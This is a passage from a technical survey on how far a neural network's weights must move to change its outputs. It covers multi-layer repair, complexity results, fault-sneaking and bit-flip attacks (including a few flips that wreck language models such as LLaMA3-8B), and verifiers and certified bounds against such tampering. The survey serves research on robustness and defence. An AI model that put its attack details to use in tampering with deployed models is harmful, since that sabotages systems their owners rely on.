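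How much changing several layers reduces the distance depends on what the change has to achieve. If the chain's output should be 0, one of the weights has to fall from 1 to 0, so the distance is 1 in every norm, no matter how many weights can change.

Changing both layers at once also doesn't shorten the distance for the toy network on the input (3, 4). As long as h₁ is off, class 1 leads class 2 by (w₇ − w₈ − 2)·h₂. Since h₂ is never negative, class 1 can't win until w₇ − w₈ exceeds 2, which takes an L∞ change of more than 1. Switching h₁ on takes an L∞ change of more than 5/7, after which class 1 can win with the output layer unchanged. So the L∞ distance is still 5/7, the same as for the hidden layer alone. The L1 and L2 distances also stay the same.

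### Choosing the values in between

Refaeli and Katz follow the suggestion to cut the network into pieces. Their tool, 3M-DNN (for "Minimal, Multi-layer Modifications"), picks a hidden layer to cut at, which they call the separation layer, and chooses new values for it before looking for weight changes. The first part has to produce these values, and the second part takes them as input. Because the values are constants, the unknown weight changes in the two parts never multiply each other.

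With one cut, the tool works as follows:

1. Run the original network on the inputs to be corrected, and record the values at the separation layer.
2. Propose a change to those values.
3. Find the smallest change to one layer of the first part that makes it produce the new values exactly.
4. Find the smallest change to one layer of the second part that gives the required classifications when the new values enter it.
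5. Combine the two costs. For the L1 norm, add them. For L∞, take the larger.
6. Keep the result if it is the cheapest so far, and return to step 2 until time runs out.

Steps 3 and 4 are single-layer problems of the kind that verifiers can already solve. More cuts allow more layers to change, with one single-layer problem for each part.

Refaeli and Katz demonstrate this on a network with one input, three hidden layers of two units each, two output scores and no biases. For the input 1, the values in the three hidden layers are (1, 1), (0.01, 100) and (10, 1). The score of class 1 is the sum of the third layer's values, 11, and the score of class 2 is its negative, −11. The repair should make the score of class 2 exceed that of class 1 by 0.1, and its size is measured in the L1 norm.

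If only one layer can change, it has to be the output layer, because the last hidden values, and therefore their sum, can't be negative. The L1 formula for the output layer gives a change of 22.1/10 = 2.21, which lowers one weight from 1 to −1.21 and makes the scores −11.1 and −11.

For the two-layer repair, they cut at the second hidden layer and change its values from (0.01, 100) to (0, 100):

- In the first part, one weight falls from 0.01 to 0, at a cost of 0.01.
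- In the second part, the last hidden layer now holds (0, 1), and the scores are 1 and −1. Raising one output weight from −1 to 1.1 makes them 1 and 1.1, at a cost of 2.1.

The total is 2.11. Refaeli and Katz point out that this is the minimum only for their choice of cut and values, and a better choice exists. Cutting at the last hidden layer and changing its values from (10, 1) to (10, 0) requires a weight change of 0.01, because the weight that carries 100 into the second unit is 0.01. The scores are then 10 and −10, and correcting them requires a further change of 20.1/10 = 2.01, for a total of 2.02.

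No modification of 2 or less can work, whichever layers change. For class 2 to win, at least one of the last hidden units must favour class 2, and each now has a weight of 1 to class 1 and −1 to class 2. The true minimum is therefore between 2 and 2.02. This minimum depends heavily on the required gap, as it did for the toy network's hidden layer. Setting both of the 0.01 weights to 0 turns the last hidden layer off and produces a tie with a total change of only 0.02.

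### Searching for good values

Any modification that 3M-DNN returns corrects the inputs, provided that the single-layer solver is sound. But the separation layer can take infinitely many values, so the tool can't try them all, and its answer is an upper bound on the distance with no proof that it is the minimum. Refaeli and Katz plotted the size of the required change for a small network with two units in the separation layer, and found that it was not a convex function of those units' values. A search that always moves to neighbouring values requiring a smaller change can therefore stop at a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

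The tool restricts the search to a grid, in which each value changes by a multiple of a fixed step, so it can miss good repairs when the step is large. The experiments used a step of 0.5, which would rule out the toy repair because that repair changes a value by 0.01. When several inputs need correcting, the tool shifts the values by the same amount for every input, although a separate shift for each input might require smaller weight changes.

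Refaeli and Katz compared three ways of searching the grid. Random search picks points anywhere. Greedy search starts from no change, tries one step up and one step down in every unit, and moves to the neighbour that needs the smallest weight change. Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play Go, simulates sequences of steps and spends more time on the promising ones.

They tested the three searches on a digit classifier with 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs, and measured changes in the L∞ norm. They cut the network at the fourth hidden layer and ran each search for up to 1,000 seconds. On 100 tasks that each required correcting one input, the average change was 0.152 with random search, 0.0133 with greedy search and 0.0139 with tree search. Average accuracy after the repair was about 69 percent with random search and 94 percent with the other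 two. On 100 tasks with two inputs, the average change was again slightly smaller with greedy search (0.0463) than with tree search (0.0478), but greedy search's average accuracy was slightly lower.

### One layer against two

The comparison of the one-layer and two-layer methods used 2,000 tasks with one input and 2,000 with two. The one-layer method could change only the output layer. The two-layer method used greedy search and could change the last layer of each part.

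| Inputs corrected | Layers changed | Average L∞ change | Largest L∞ change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0307 | 0.1875 | 0.9394 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0305 | 0.1699 | 0.9397 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0464 | 0.2080 | 0.9163 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0459 | 0.2041 | 0.9178 |

Refaeli and Katz call the two-layer method superior, but its average change was only about 1 percent smaller than the one-layer method's. The difference in accuracy for one input is 0.0003, or three images in a test set of 10,000. The results also list a minimum accuracy of 0.9565 and a maximum of 0.5856 for the two-layer method on one input. These two figures appear to be swapped, since in reverse order they almost match the one-layer method's range of 0.585 to 0.9562.

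These results don't show how much smaller the weight change could be if a second layer also changed, because the search may have made little progress. With 20 units at the cut, a greedy step has 40 neighbours to try, and each requires solving two single-layer problems. Completing one step in 1,000 seconds would mean solving each problem in 12.5 seconds on average. The one-layer method usually finished within a minute, so the time limit may often have allowed only a step or two.

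The three-layer trial shows the same difficulty more plainly. Refaeli and Katz ran it once, on one input, with a one-hour limit. It found a change of 0.251, which left the network with an accuracy of 88.6 percent. This change is larger than any of the 2,000 that the one-layer method found for single inputs. The true distance with three layers can't be larger than the distance with one, because a search can always keep the values at the cuts and change only the output layer. The larger figure therefore means that the search missed a smaller change.

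### Problems about real numbers

A better search would help, but the products may make an exact general method infeasible. A problem is in the complexity class NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network produce a bad output is in NP, because that input can serve as the evidence.

Modification problems with products belong to a larger class called ∃ℝ, short for "existential theory of the reals". The basic problem in ∃ℝ is to decide whether any real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A problem belongs to ∃ℝ if a computer can quickly translate it into this form. It is ∃ℝ-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in ∃ℝ into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class.

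The modification problem for a finite set of inputs is easy to write as equations and inequalities, even when all layers can change. The unknowns are the weights and the value of each unit on each input. Each unit gives a polynomial equation, with "or" between the two cases of a ReLU, and the budget and the required classifications give inequalities.

∃ℝ differs from NP in that the evidence may be hard to write down. For example, the equation x·x = 2 has integer coefficients, but its solutions have infinitely many digits. If the weights can only take values from a finite grid, as they do in any computer's memory, the changed network is short evidence that anyone can check by running it, so that version of the modification problem is in NP.

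Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ, and most researchers believe that ∃ℝ contains harder ones. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) explains that well-developed general solvers handle many NP-complete problems, but no comparable solvers exist for ∃ℝ-complete ones. The known exact methods come from algebraic geometry, and their running time grows at least exponentially with the number of unknowns. Good approximate methods may still exist. Gradient descent trains networks with millions of units, although usually without a guarantee.

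### Hardness without any ReLUs

Wurm proves that products of weights are enough to make the following problem ∃ℝ-complete. Each weight can take any value in its own small interval, and the question is whether some choice of weights and permitted input makes the network produce a specified output. The problem models memory faults and imprecise hardware.

The proof translates a known ∃ℝ-complete problem into a network. That problem has unknowns confined to short intervals between 1/2 and 2, and two kinds of equation, a + b = c and a·b = 1. Wurm's network has a single input, held at 1, and its units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, with no ReLU. The translation has three parts:

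1. For each unknown a, a weight with the same interval leads from the input to a unit. Since the input is 1, the unit's value is the weight, and it stands for a.
2. For each equation a + b = c, the output specification requires the matching units to satisfy the same equation.
3. For each equation a·b = 1, a new weight q appears on two connections. One leads from the input to a new unit, whose value is therefore q. The other leads from a's unit to a second new unit, whose value is q·a. The output specification requires the first new unit to equal b's unit and the second to equal 1.

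Suppose a + a = b and a·b = 1, with a between 0.70 and 0.71 and b between 1.41 and 1.42. Then 2a² = 1, so a is 1/√2, or about 0.7071, and b is √2. Weights that produce the specified output therefore exist, but they cannot all be written with finitely many digits.

If the weights were exact and only the input could vary, the same network would be linear and a linear program could solve the problem. The problem is harder only because of the products that appear when the weights vary. Using ReLU units doesn't change this, because every value in the construction is positive.

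For a network with P weights, the problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when every interval has to be narrower than 1/P, 1/P² or any other fixed power of 1/P. Manufacturers of analog chips therefore can't make the problem easier in the worst case just by tightening their tolerances. Many verifiers rely on mixed-integer linear programs, which would need the weights as extra unknowns to handle this problem. Wurm concludes that no reformulation of reasonable size can fit the problem into such a program unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

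A second result, closer to classification, concerns whether every choice of weights within the intervals keeps the output in a safe region. For ReLU networks this problem is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of problems whose complements are in ∃ℝ. A single inequality is enough to define the safe region here. Wurm adds a layer that computes the size of the error in each equation and sums these errors into one output. This output is 0 when all the equations hold and positive otherwise, so the problem is to decide whether it stays above 0. If the output is the score of one class and the other class always scores 0, this means deciding whether any permitted weights can reduce the first class's lead to 0.

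### What the proofs leave open

Wurm's proof depends on the weight q appearing on two connections. This is realistic for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. In a fully connected network, each weight belongs to one connection, and separate intervals cannot force two weights to be equal. The proof still works if the problem can include linear equations between weights, but without them the difficulty of the problem is an open question. It is also an open question when only one weight is uncertain.

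The construction also holds many weights fixed. A minimal modification problem in the L∞ norm lets every weight change by up to the same amount, so Wurm's theorem doesn't directly cover it. The paper is a preprint from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. Wurm says that a language model helped draft arguments and that he checked every proof himself.

Research on training gives some evidence about networks without shared weights, since training resembles modification with no limit on distance. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), by Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, proved the result in its title for networks with a specially chosen pattern of missing connections, and conjectured that it also holds for fully connected ones. Bertschinger and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks. Deciding whether a fully connected network with one hidden layer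 can fit a given set of inputs and outputs exactly is ∃ℝ-complete, even with only two input units and two output units. With one output unit, the problem is only NP-complete.

That result doesn't settle the modification problem, which limits the weight change and usually requires particular labels rather than exact outputs. The result also depends on having many data points, because a network with more hidden units than data points can always fit them exactly, provided that no input appears with two different outputs. Most repairs of one or two inputs are therefore far from the hard cases.

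Exactness is important in all these proofs. An engineer is usually content with a distance correct to a few decimal places, and a small tolerance would remove the need for numbers like √2. Bertschinger and colleagues think that approximate training might be in NP, but they know of no proof. They also warn that approximate solutions to ∃ℝ-complete problems have tended to be hard to find in practice. All these results concern the worst case, so they don't show that the nearest modification of any particular trained network is hard to find.

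### Rules over a region and weights on a grid

Repair is harder still when the output must obey a rule on every input in a region. The problem is then to decide whether any single modification works for all of those inputs. The repair loop that adds one counterexample at a time splits this problem into two stages, first looking for a modification and then checking it against all the inputs.

Wurm studies a version that also limits how many weights can change. If the changed weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. The answer to a problem in this class is "yes" when some choice works against every possible reply, where the choice and the reply both have polynomial length. If the weights can be any real numbers within linear limits, the problem is in ∃∀ℝ, one level above ∃ℝ. This class has the same two stages, but the choice and the reply consist of real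 numbers and are checked with polynomial equations and inequalities.

These are the upper limits mentioned earlier. Wurm only conjectures that the problems are complete for these classes, so either problem might be easier.

Wurm concludes that rounding changes the problem. Repair tools often search over continuous weights and then round the result, and the rounded network may no longer obey the rule. In the example with √2, rounding the weights to 0.71 and 1.41 gives a product of 1.0011 instead of 1. He recommends that tool designers state which of the two problems their tool solves.

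Wurm also studies watermark removal, where the thief can use any network up to a given size, as long as it matches the original on all ordinary inputs and mislabels at least one secret input. Deciding whether such a network exists is in Σ₂ᵖ if the new weights have a limited number of digits. Wurm considers it more realistic for the thief to make small changes to the existing weights, but he doesn't classify the complexity of that version separately.

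### The versions compared

In the table, "continuous" means weights can take any real value, and "grid" means they come from a finite set. An exact method finds the minimum or comes as close to it as the user asks. For problems without an exact method, researchers can still compute sound lower bounds, which may be smaller than the true distance.

| Layers changed | Inputs | Norm or limit | Weights | What is known |
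|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | finite set, target labels given | L1, L∞ | continuous | A linear program finds the minimum efficiently. |
| Output layer | finite set, target labels given | L2 | continuous | A quadratic program finds the minimum efficiently. |
| Output layer | finite set, any new label accepted | L1, L∞ | continuous | A mixed-integer linear program finds the minimum, but can take exponential time. |
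| One hidden layer | finite set | L1, L∞ | continuous | Verifiers with binary search find the minimum, but can take exponential time. The yes-or-no version is in NP. |
| One hidden layer of a decoupled network | finite set | L1, L∞ | continuous | A linear program finds the minimum efficiently, but for a different kind of network. |
| Output layer, or one layer of a decoupled network | region | L1, L∞ | continuous | A linear program over corner points finds the minimum, but the number of points can grow exponentially. |
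| One hidden layer of an ordinary network | region | L1, L∞ | continuous | The counterexample loop finds the minimum if it stops, but it may never stop. |
| Several | finite set | L1, L2, L∞ | continuous | The yes-or-no version is in ∃ℝ. 3M-DNN gives upper bounds in L1 and L∞. |
| Several | finite set | L1, L2, L∞ | grid | The yes-or-no version is in NP. |
| Several, with shared weights | one fixed input | separate interval for each weight | continuous | Reaching a specified output is ∃ℝ-complete, even without ReLUs. |
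| Several, without shared weights | one fixed input | separate interval for each weight | continuous | The problem is in ∃ℝ. Whether it is ∃ℝ-complete is open. |
| Any | region | number of changed weights | grid | The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. Completeness is a conjecture. |
| Any | region | number of changed weights, within linear limits | continuous | The problem is in ∃∀ℝ. Completeness is a conjecture. |

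## Counting changed weights and flipped bits

A memory fault may change only one weight among millions, but it can change that weight by a very large amount. For such faults, counting the changes is often more useful than measuring their size.

Each additional change also makes more work for someone tampering with a network, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Fault Sneaking Attack*. Repairs with few changes are easier to review before approval. The collision-avoidance repairs that Goldberger and colleagues found changed only one or two weights, which a reviewer could test one at a time. An L∞ repair that moves nearly every weight slightly is harder to review.

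### Why the fewest changes are hard to find

The two toy networks compared earlier differ in six of their eight weights, so their L0 distance, written ‖δ‖₀, is 6. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.

For a single input with no other requirements, the L0 distance is at most 1 if the output biases can change freely, because raising the bias of any class far enough makes the network predict that class. The same change would also make the network predict that class for most other inputs, so the problem is interesting only with further conditions, such as a limit on the size of each weight or a list of inputs that must keep their labels.

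Under those conditions, we have to choose which weights to change as well as how far to move them. For an output layer with 1,500 weights, a linear program can check whether changing one particular set of weights is enough, but there are about 1.1 million pairs and about 63 trillion sets of five.

Gradients don't help minimize the number of changed weights, because moving an already changed weight a little further leaves the count the same. A single linear program can't express the count either, because the modification halfway between two solutions that each change a different weight changes both weights. A mixed-integer linear program can use a 0-or-1 variable for each weight to record whether it changes, but solving the program may take exponential time.

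The L1 norm is a common substitute for the number of changed weights. For the output layer, a solver can always return an L1 minimum that changes no more weights than there are inequalities on the scores. This limit is often small, although a different solution may change fewer weights.

### Fault sneaking

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues used one method to minimise either L0 or L2. They started with R images, gave new target labels to S of them, and required the other R − S to keep their labels. The method minimises the sum of two terms:

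- D, the size of the modification, measured in L0 or L2
- G, a weighted total of how far each image's required class trails its best rival, with zero for every image where the required class wins

The method keeps two copies of the modification and updates them in turn, reducing D in one copy and G in the other, with a penalty that pulls the copies together. Only the update for D depends on the norm. For L0, this update sets small entries to zero and leaves large ones unchanged, while for L2 it shrinks all entries by the same factor.

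The experiments changed the output layer of a digit classifier, which has 2,010 weights and biases. As expected, the L0 version changed fewer of them but moved them further:

| Images given new labels | Images keeping their labels | Version | Weights and biases changed | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | L0 | 1,026 | 863 |
| 1 | 9 | L2 | 1,431 | 393 |
| 5 | 15 | L0 | 1,606 | 498 |
| 5 | 15 | L2 | 1,964 | 226 |

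These figures are upper bounds, and some are very loose. The method changed 222 parameters to relabel one image when it could ignore all others, although changing one bias would have been enough. For 16 images, it changed 1,755. If that task has a solution, an L1 linear program could find one with at most 144 changes, because 16 images with nine rival classes each give 144 inequalities.

The results for different numbers of images also suggest that the search missed the minimum. With five images to relabel, the L2 size of the weight change fell from 344 to 226 when the number of images that had to keep their labels rose from 5 to 15. If the 15 images include the 5, the added requirements can't make the minimum smaller.

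Holding more labels fixed protected the network's accuracy. The digit classifier originally scored 99.5 percent on test images. Its accuracy fell to 29.7 percent when 16 images were relabelled and the labels of 34 others were held fixed, but only to 96.9 percent when 984 were held fixed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 79.5 percent to 18.3 and 76.4 percent in the same two tests. With one image relabelled and 999 held fixed, the loss was about 1 percentage point or less on both datasets.

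When the goal was to relabel more than ten images, the method usually succeeded on only about ten. Zhao and colleagues interpret this limit as the network's tolerance for hidden faults. Their search also missed much smaller modifications, so the limit may be partly due to the search.

### Distance in bits

A memory fault changes bits, and each weight is stored as many bits. The Hamming distance between two bit strings is the number of positions where they differ. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, extend this to whole networks by adding up the Hamming distances between the original and changed weights in every layer. If each weight has b bits, the Hamming distance is between one and b times the L0 distance.

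The effect of a flip depends on the number format. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, describe the standard 32-bit floating-point format, which has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. If E and M are the exponent and mantissa bits read as whole numbers, an ordinary stored number is

±2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/2²³)

For 0.5, E is 126 and M is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to E, making it 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit adds only 2⁻²⁴, less than a ten-millionth.

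Many networks instead store their weights as 8-bit integers to save memory. Each weight equals its integer, which ranges from −128 to 127, multiplied by a step size, which Rakin and colleagues set to the layer's largest weight divided by 127. The eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so flipping the top bit changes the weight by 128 steps and flipping the lowest bit changes it by one.

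| Format | Original number | Bit flipped | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | sign bit | −0.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | lowest mantissa bit | about 0.50000006 |
| 8-bit integer | 40 | top bit | −88 |
| 8-bit integer | 40 | lowest bit | 41 |

A small numerical change to a weight can require many bit flips. In 8-bit integers, −1 is 11111111 and 0 is 00000000, so changing a weight from −1 to 0 flips all eight bits. Changing it from 0 to −128, which is 10000000, flips only one.

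In simulations by Rakin and colleagues, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen floating-point weight made an image classifier useless. The 8-bit format limits the damage, because no single flip can change a weight by much more than the magnitude of the largest weight in its layer. That is still a big change, and an L∞ guarantee that covers it would have to hold even if every weight in the layer moved that far.

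### How few flips are enough

The goal of most bit-flip experiments is to ruin a network's accuracy rather than change how it classifies one input. Rakin and colleagues studied an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an image classifier whose weights take up 93 million bits. Their search found 13 flips that lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent, which is no better than guessing. A hundred random flips lowered it by less than 1 percentage point.

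The search is heuristic, so 13 is an upper bound. Rakin and colleagues ran it five times on each of several smaller networks, using a different sample of images for each run. For one 8-bit network, the runs took 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips to bring accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 11 percent. The distance to a network that inaccurate is therefore at most 8 and could be smaller. In a run on another network, the search made 23 flips but ended at a Hamming distance of 21 from the original network, because it flipped one bit and later flipped it back.

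Later researchers reported equally small numbers of bit flips for language models. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) cites a result that three flips lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 67.3 percent to zero.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used each of five search methods to select 64 bits in each of three language models. They flipped each bit separately, with the affected weights stored as 8-bit integers, and tested the model on 1,140 multiple-choice questions. The table shows how many of each set of 64 flips cut accuracy by at least half.

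| Model | Accuracy before | Flips that at least halved it, by search method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64.1 percent | 1, 12, 1, 62, 44 |
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1 percent | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.4 percent | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 |

Each model has at least one bit whose flip halves its accuracy, so the Hamming distance to that outcome is 1. For Gemma-2-2B, four of the five methods found no such bit. Someone using only those four might have concluded that no single flip could halve the model's accuracy.

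The low counts for Llama-2-7B depend partly on the threshold, which is a relative drop in accuracy of half. Guessing among four answers would score about 25 percent, a relative drop of 47 percent from the model's starting accuracy and just short of that threshold. A flip can also change the model's behaviour greatly without lowering accuracy much. At least 14 of the flips in Llama-2-7B lowered accuracy by less than a tenth but made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions.

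Rounding the weights to 8 bits doesn't protect the numbers that stay at higher precision. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, point out that networks with 8-bit weights often keep their biases as 32-bit integers, where a flip can change the value much more. In six image and speech classifiers, they found that the average squared difference in the scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large after a random flip in a typical bias tensor (a group of biases stored together) as after one in a typical 8-bit weight tensor.

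In simulations on ten models, including four language models, flipping bits in these high-precision numbers reduced accuracy to chance in at least 81.5 percent of runs on each model. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips. The 8-bit weights hold between 90.3 and 99.8 percent of the parameter bits in the six classifiers, which helps explain why random flips usually do little harm.

Accidental faults are closer to random flips than to the worst case. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tests random flips on an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small language model, by flipping 0.03 percent of the bits in its main weights, or up to about 300,000 bits. Most of the 500 trials left the model close to normal, but 26 raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, above 100, and the worst raised it to 6,442. The same number of flips can therefore do little harm or severe damage, depending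 on where they land.

The most damaging bits may be confined to a small part of the network. *SANAI* (2026) estimates that the damage in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the top 1 percent of its weights. Protecting the layers that hold them, about a quarter of the model, kept accuracy at 95 percent when 6 percent of the bits in those layers' memory flipped. Also protecting the next 8 percent of weights brought no further gain.

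### Proving that no allowed flip matters

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool for checking quantised networks. The weights of these networks have been rounded to a small set of values, in this case 4-bit or 8-bit integers. The user supplies a network, a region of inputs that should all receive the same label, and a limit on the bit flips. The tool tries to prove that no allowed flip changes the label anywhere in the region, or to find a flip and an input for which the label changes. The experiments allowed up to one, two or four flipped bits in one weight or bias at a time.

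Each weight has only finitely many flipped values, so an ordinary verifier could check them one by one. But even a network with 52,460 parameters has 419,680 single flips at 8 bits, and about 8.5 million ways to flip up to four bits in one parameter. BFAVerifier checks many of these together:

1. Replace one weight with a symbolic parameter, an unknown that can take any value in an interval containing all the flipped values.
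2. Split the interval into negative and positive parts, because the bounds are looser when the weight could have either sign.
3. Calculate bounds on the scores that hold for every weight in the interval and every input in the region. If the correct class always wins, all the flips in that interval are safe.
4. Otherwise, halve the interval and try again, down to single values if necessary. If any value remains unproved, add the weight to a list of suspects.
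5. Repeat for every other weight and bias, then pass the suspects to an exact solver.

In one of the paper's examples, a 4-bit output weight holds the integer −1, whose bits are 1111. Flipping one bit turns it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. On the input (1, 1), the first class scores 0 and the second class, whose score depends on this weight, scores −0.14. Changing the weight to 7 raises the second score to 1, which changes the classification. The three negative values lower that score further, so the classification stays the same.

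BFAVerifier computes the bounds using SymPoly, an abstract domain (a simplified way of describing a set of possible values) that extends DeepPoly. For each unit, DeepPoly keeps a numerical range and two linear formulas in the values of earlier units, which give a lower and an upper bound on the unit's value. DeepPoly assumes fixed weights, but SymPoly also handles an unknown weight that multiplies the output of a ReLU. It bounds the weight and the ReLU together, which gives tighter bounds than bounding the ReLU first and multiplying afterwards.

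These bounds include every score the network can produce, and possibly some that it can't, so a proof is reliable but a suspect weight may be harmless. The exact stage settles this with a mixed-integer linear program that has a 0-or-1 variable for each possible flip of each suspect. Exactly one of these variables must be 1. The other constraints describe the network and the input region, and require a wrong class to score highest. If the program has no solution, the network is safe. This works because the solver only has to choose from a finite list of values, whereas products of continuous unknown weights wouldn't fit into such a program.

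Together, the bounds and the exact stage determined whether the network was safe or unsafe in each of the 2,160 tasks on small digit classifiers, which had between 8,280 and 52,460 parameters. The table includes the 120 tasks for which Zhang and colleagues give a breakdown, and results for larger digit classifiers and for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. All the properties held before any bits flipped.

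| Networks | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifiers, 8-bit, one image and one flip at a time | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 100 units | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digit classifiers with five hidden layers of 100 units | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| ACAS Xu, six hidden layers of 50 units | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

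On the ACAS Xu networks, the bounds alone proved an average of at least 98 percent of the parameters safe for each rule. Most tasks still failed, because a single vulnerable parameter is enough to fail a task. The list of suspect parameters is still useful in these cases, since an owner can limit protection to those.

The exact stage doesn't apply to smooth activation functions. For two types of network with three hidden layers of 100 units, the bounds alone proved 347 of 360 tasks with sigmoid and 311 with tanh. Zhang and colleagues also tried the bounds on networks with up to about 6 million parameters, but checked only a random sample of weights and biases in each layer. Across these networks, the bounds proved roughly 95 to 99 percent of the sampled parameters safe. For the 8-bit networks, this took about 15 hours of computation on graphics processors, compared with 488 hours for checking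 each flip separately.

A proof for up to four flips in one weight doesn't cover two flips in different weights, so it shows only that the Hamming distance to the nearest network with a different answer is at least two. Extending the method to two weights at a time would require considering almost 1.4 billion pairs in the network with 52,460 parameters. BFAVerifier's test networks also store biases with as few bits as the weights, so the results don't cover the 32-bit biases that Abumandour and colleagues found so sensitive.

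## Proving that no small change alters the classification

BFAVerifier's proofs cover changes to one weight at a time, but further training and analog noise change every weight a little. A certified radius covers such changes. It is a size, measured in a stated norm, below which every change to the weights is proven to leave the label of a given input the same. The radius is therefore a lower bound on the distance to the nearest network that classifies the input differently. If a watermark owner needs a hundred secret labels to stay unchanged, the certified radius for the whole set is the smallest of the hundred radii.

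The exact distance is usually too hard to compute when several layers can change. Certificates therefore use simpler lower bounds, which are faster to compute but smaller than the true distance.

### Following the error through the layers

Suppose that every weight in the network can move by at most t, which is a limit in the L∞ norm. Take one layer with weight matrix W and n inputs. Let h be the list of values that enters this layer in the original network, and h′ the list that enters it after the earlier layers have changed. The old error is the largest difference between matching entries of h and h′. If the layer's own weights change by Δ, its sums change by

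(W + Δ)h′ − Wh = (W + Δ)(h′ − h) + Δh

The first term on the right is the error from earlier layers, multiplied by the changed weights. The second is new error from this layer. For a matrix, let ‖W‖∞ be the largest row sum of absolute weights. Changing each of the n weights in a row by at most t raises that sum by at most nt, so

new error ≤ (‖W‖∞ + nt) × old error + t‖h‖₁

A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the same limit holds after it. The error starts at 0 because the input is fixed. If the biases can also change by up to t, each layer adds another t to the error.

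Applying the formula to each layer in turn gives the final error, which is the most that any score can move. The chosen class's score can fall by this much while a rival's rises by the same amount, so the label cannot change if twice the final error is below the margin.

For the toy network on the input (3, 4), the calculation is:

1. The input values add up to 7, so the error in the hidden values is at most 7t.
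2. The output layer has two inputs and row sums of 2, and the hidden values (0, 2) add up to 2. The error in the scores is therefore at most (2 + 2t)·7t + 2t = 16t + 14t².
3. The margin is 4, so the label is safe while 32t + 28t² is below 4.

This proves that the classification cannot change for any t below about 0.114. At t = 0.1, no score can move by more than 1.74, so the difference between two scores can change by at most 3.48. At t = 0.12, the limits are 2.12 for each score and 4.24 for the difference, which is too large for the proof to work.

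### Why the radius is too small

The true distance to a tie is 2/7, or about 0.286, even when both layers can change. Another simple method, interval propagation, finds this distance exactly. It keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit, instead of one error for the whole layer.

At t = 0.2, the sum entering h₁ lies between −6.4 and −3.6, so h₁ stays at 0. The sum entering h₂ lies between 0.6 and 3.4. The weight from h₂ to class 2 is at least 0.8, so class 2 scores at least 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. By the same reasoning, class 1 scores at most −0.48. In general, class 2 leads by at least 2(1 − t)(2 − 7t), which stays positive until t = 2/7.

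The layer formula reaches only 0.114 for two reasons. It counts an error of 7t in h₁, although a small change can't switch that unit on. Leaving out this error would raise the radius to 0.193. The rest of the gap comes from the sign of the 7t² term. The lowest possible score of class 2 is (1 − t)(2 − 7t) = 2 − 9t + 7t², but the formula gives 2 − 9t − 7t² because it combines the fall in h₂ with an increase in the outgoing weight, although the score is lowest when both decrease.

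These losses multiply with depth. Each further layer multiplies the earlier error by its largest row sum of absolute weights, as if every weight in that row passed the error on in the same direction. In most networks, positive and negative weights cancel much of the error. Suppose ten layers of two units each have the weights 1 and 1 in one row and 1 and −1 in the other, and biases keep all the ReLUs on. An error of the same size in both units grows by a factor of 32 over the ten layers, because every two layers double it. The formula gives a factor of 1,024, because the absolute weights in each row sum to 2. It is therefore 32 times too high for ten layers, and would be 1,024 times too high for twenty.

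Interval propagation also gets looser in deeper networks, because it treats the units in a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose a hidden unit's value lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the next layer makes two copies of it. Subtracting one copy from the other always gives 0, but interval propagation gives a range from −1 to 1.

### Straight lines around each ReLU

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, reduced this loss by tracking how each score depends on the changed weights. In their threat model, an attacker can change each weight by up to t but leaves the input unaltered. The label is certified at t if the true class still has the highest score in the worst case.

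Their main theorem lets one layer change, which can be any layer. Everything before that layer stays constant, so the method only has to follow the layers after it:

1. Find the lowest and highest possible sum entering each ReLU. Call them l and u.
2. If l and u are both positive, the ReLU passes its sum through. If both are negative, it outputs 0. Neither case needs an approximation.
3. If l is negative and u is positive, enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines. For a sum y, its output is at least uy/(u − l) and at most u(y − l)/(u − l).
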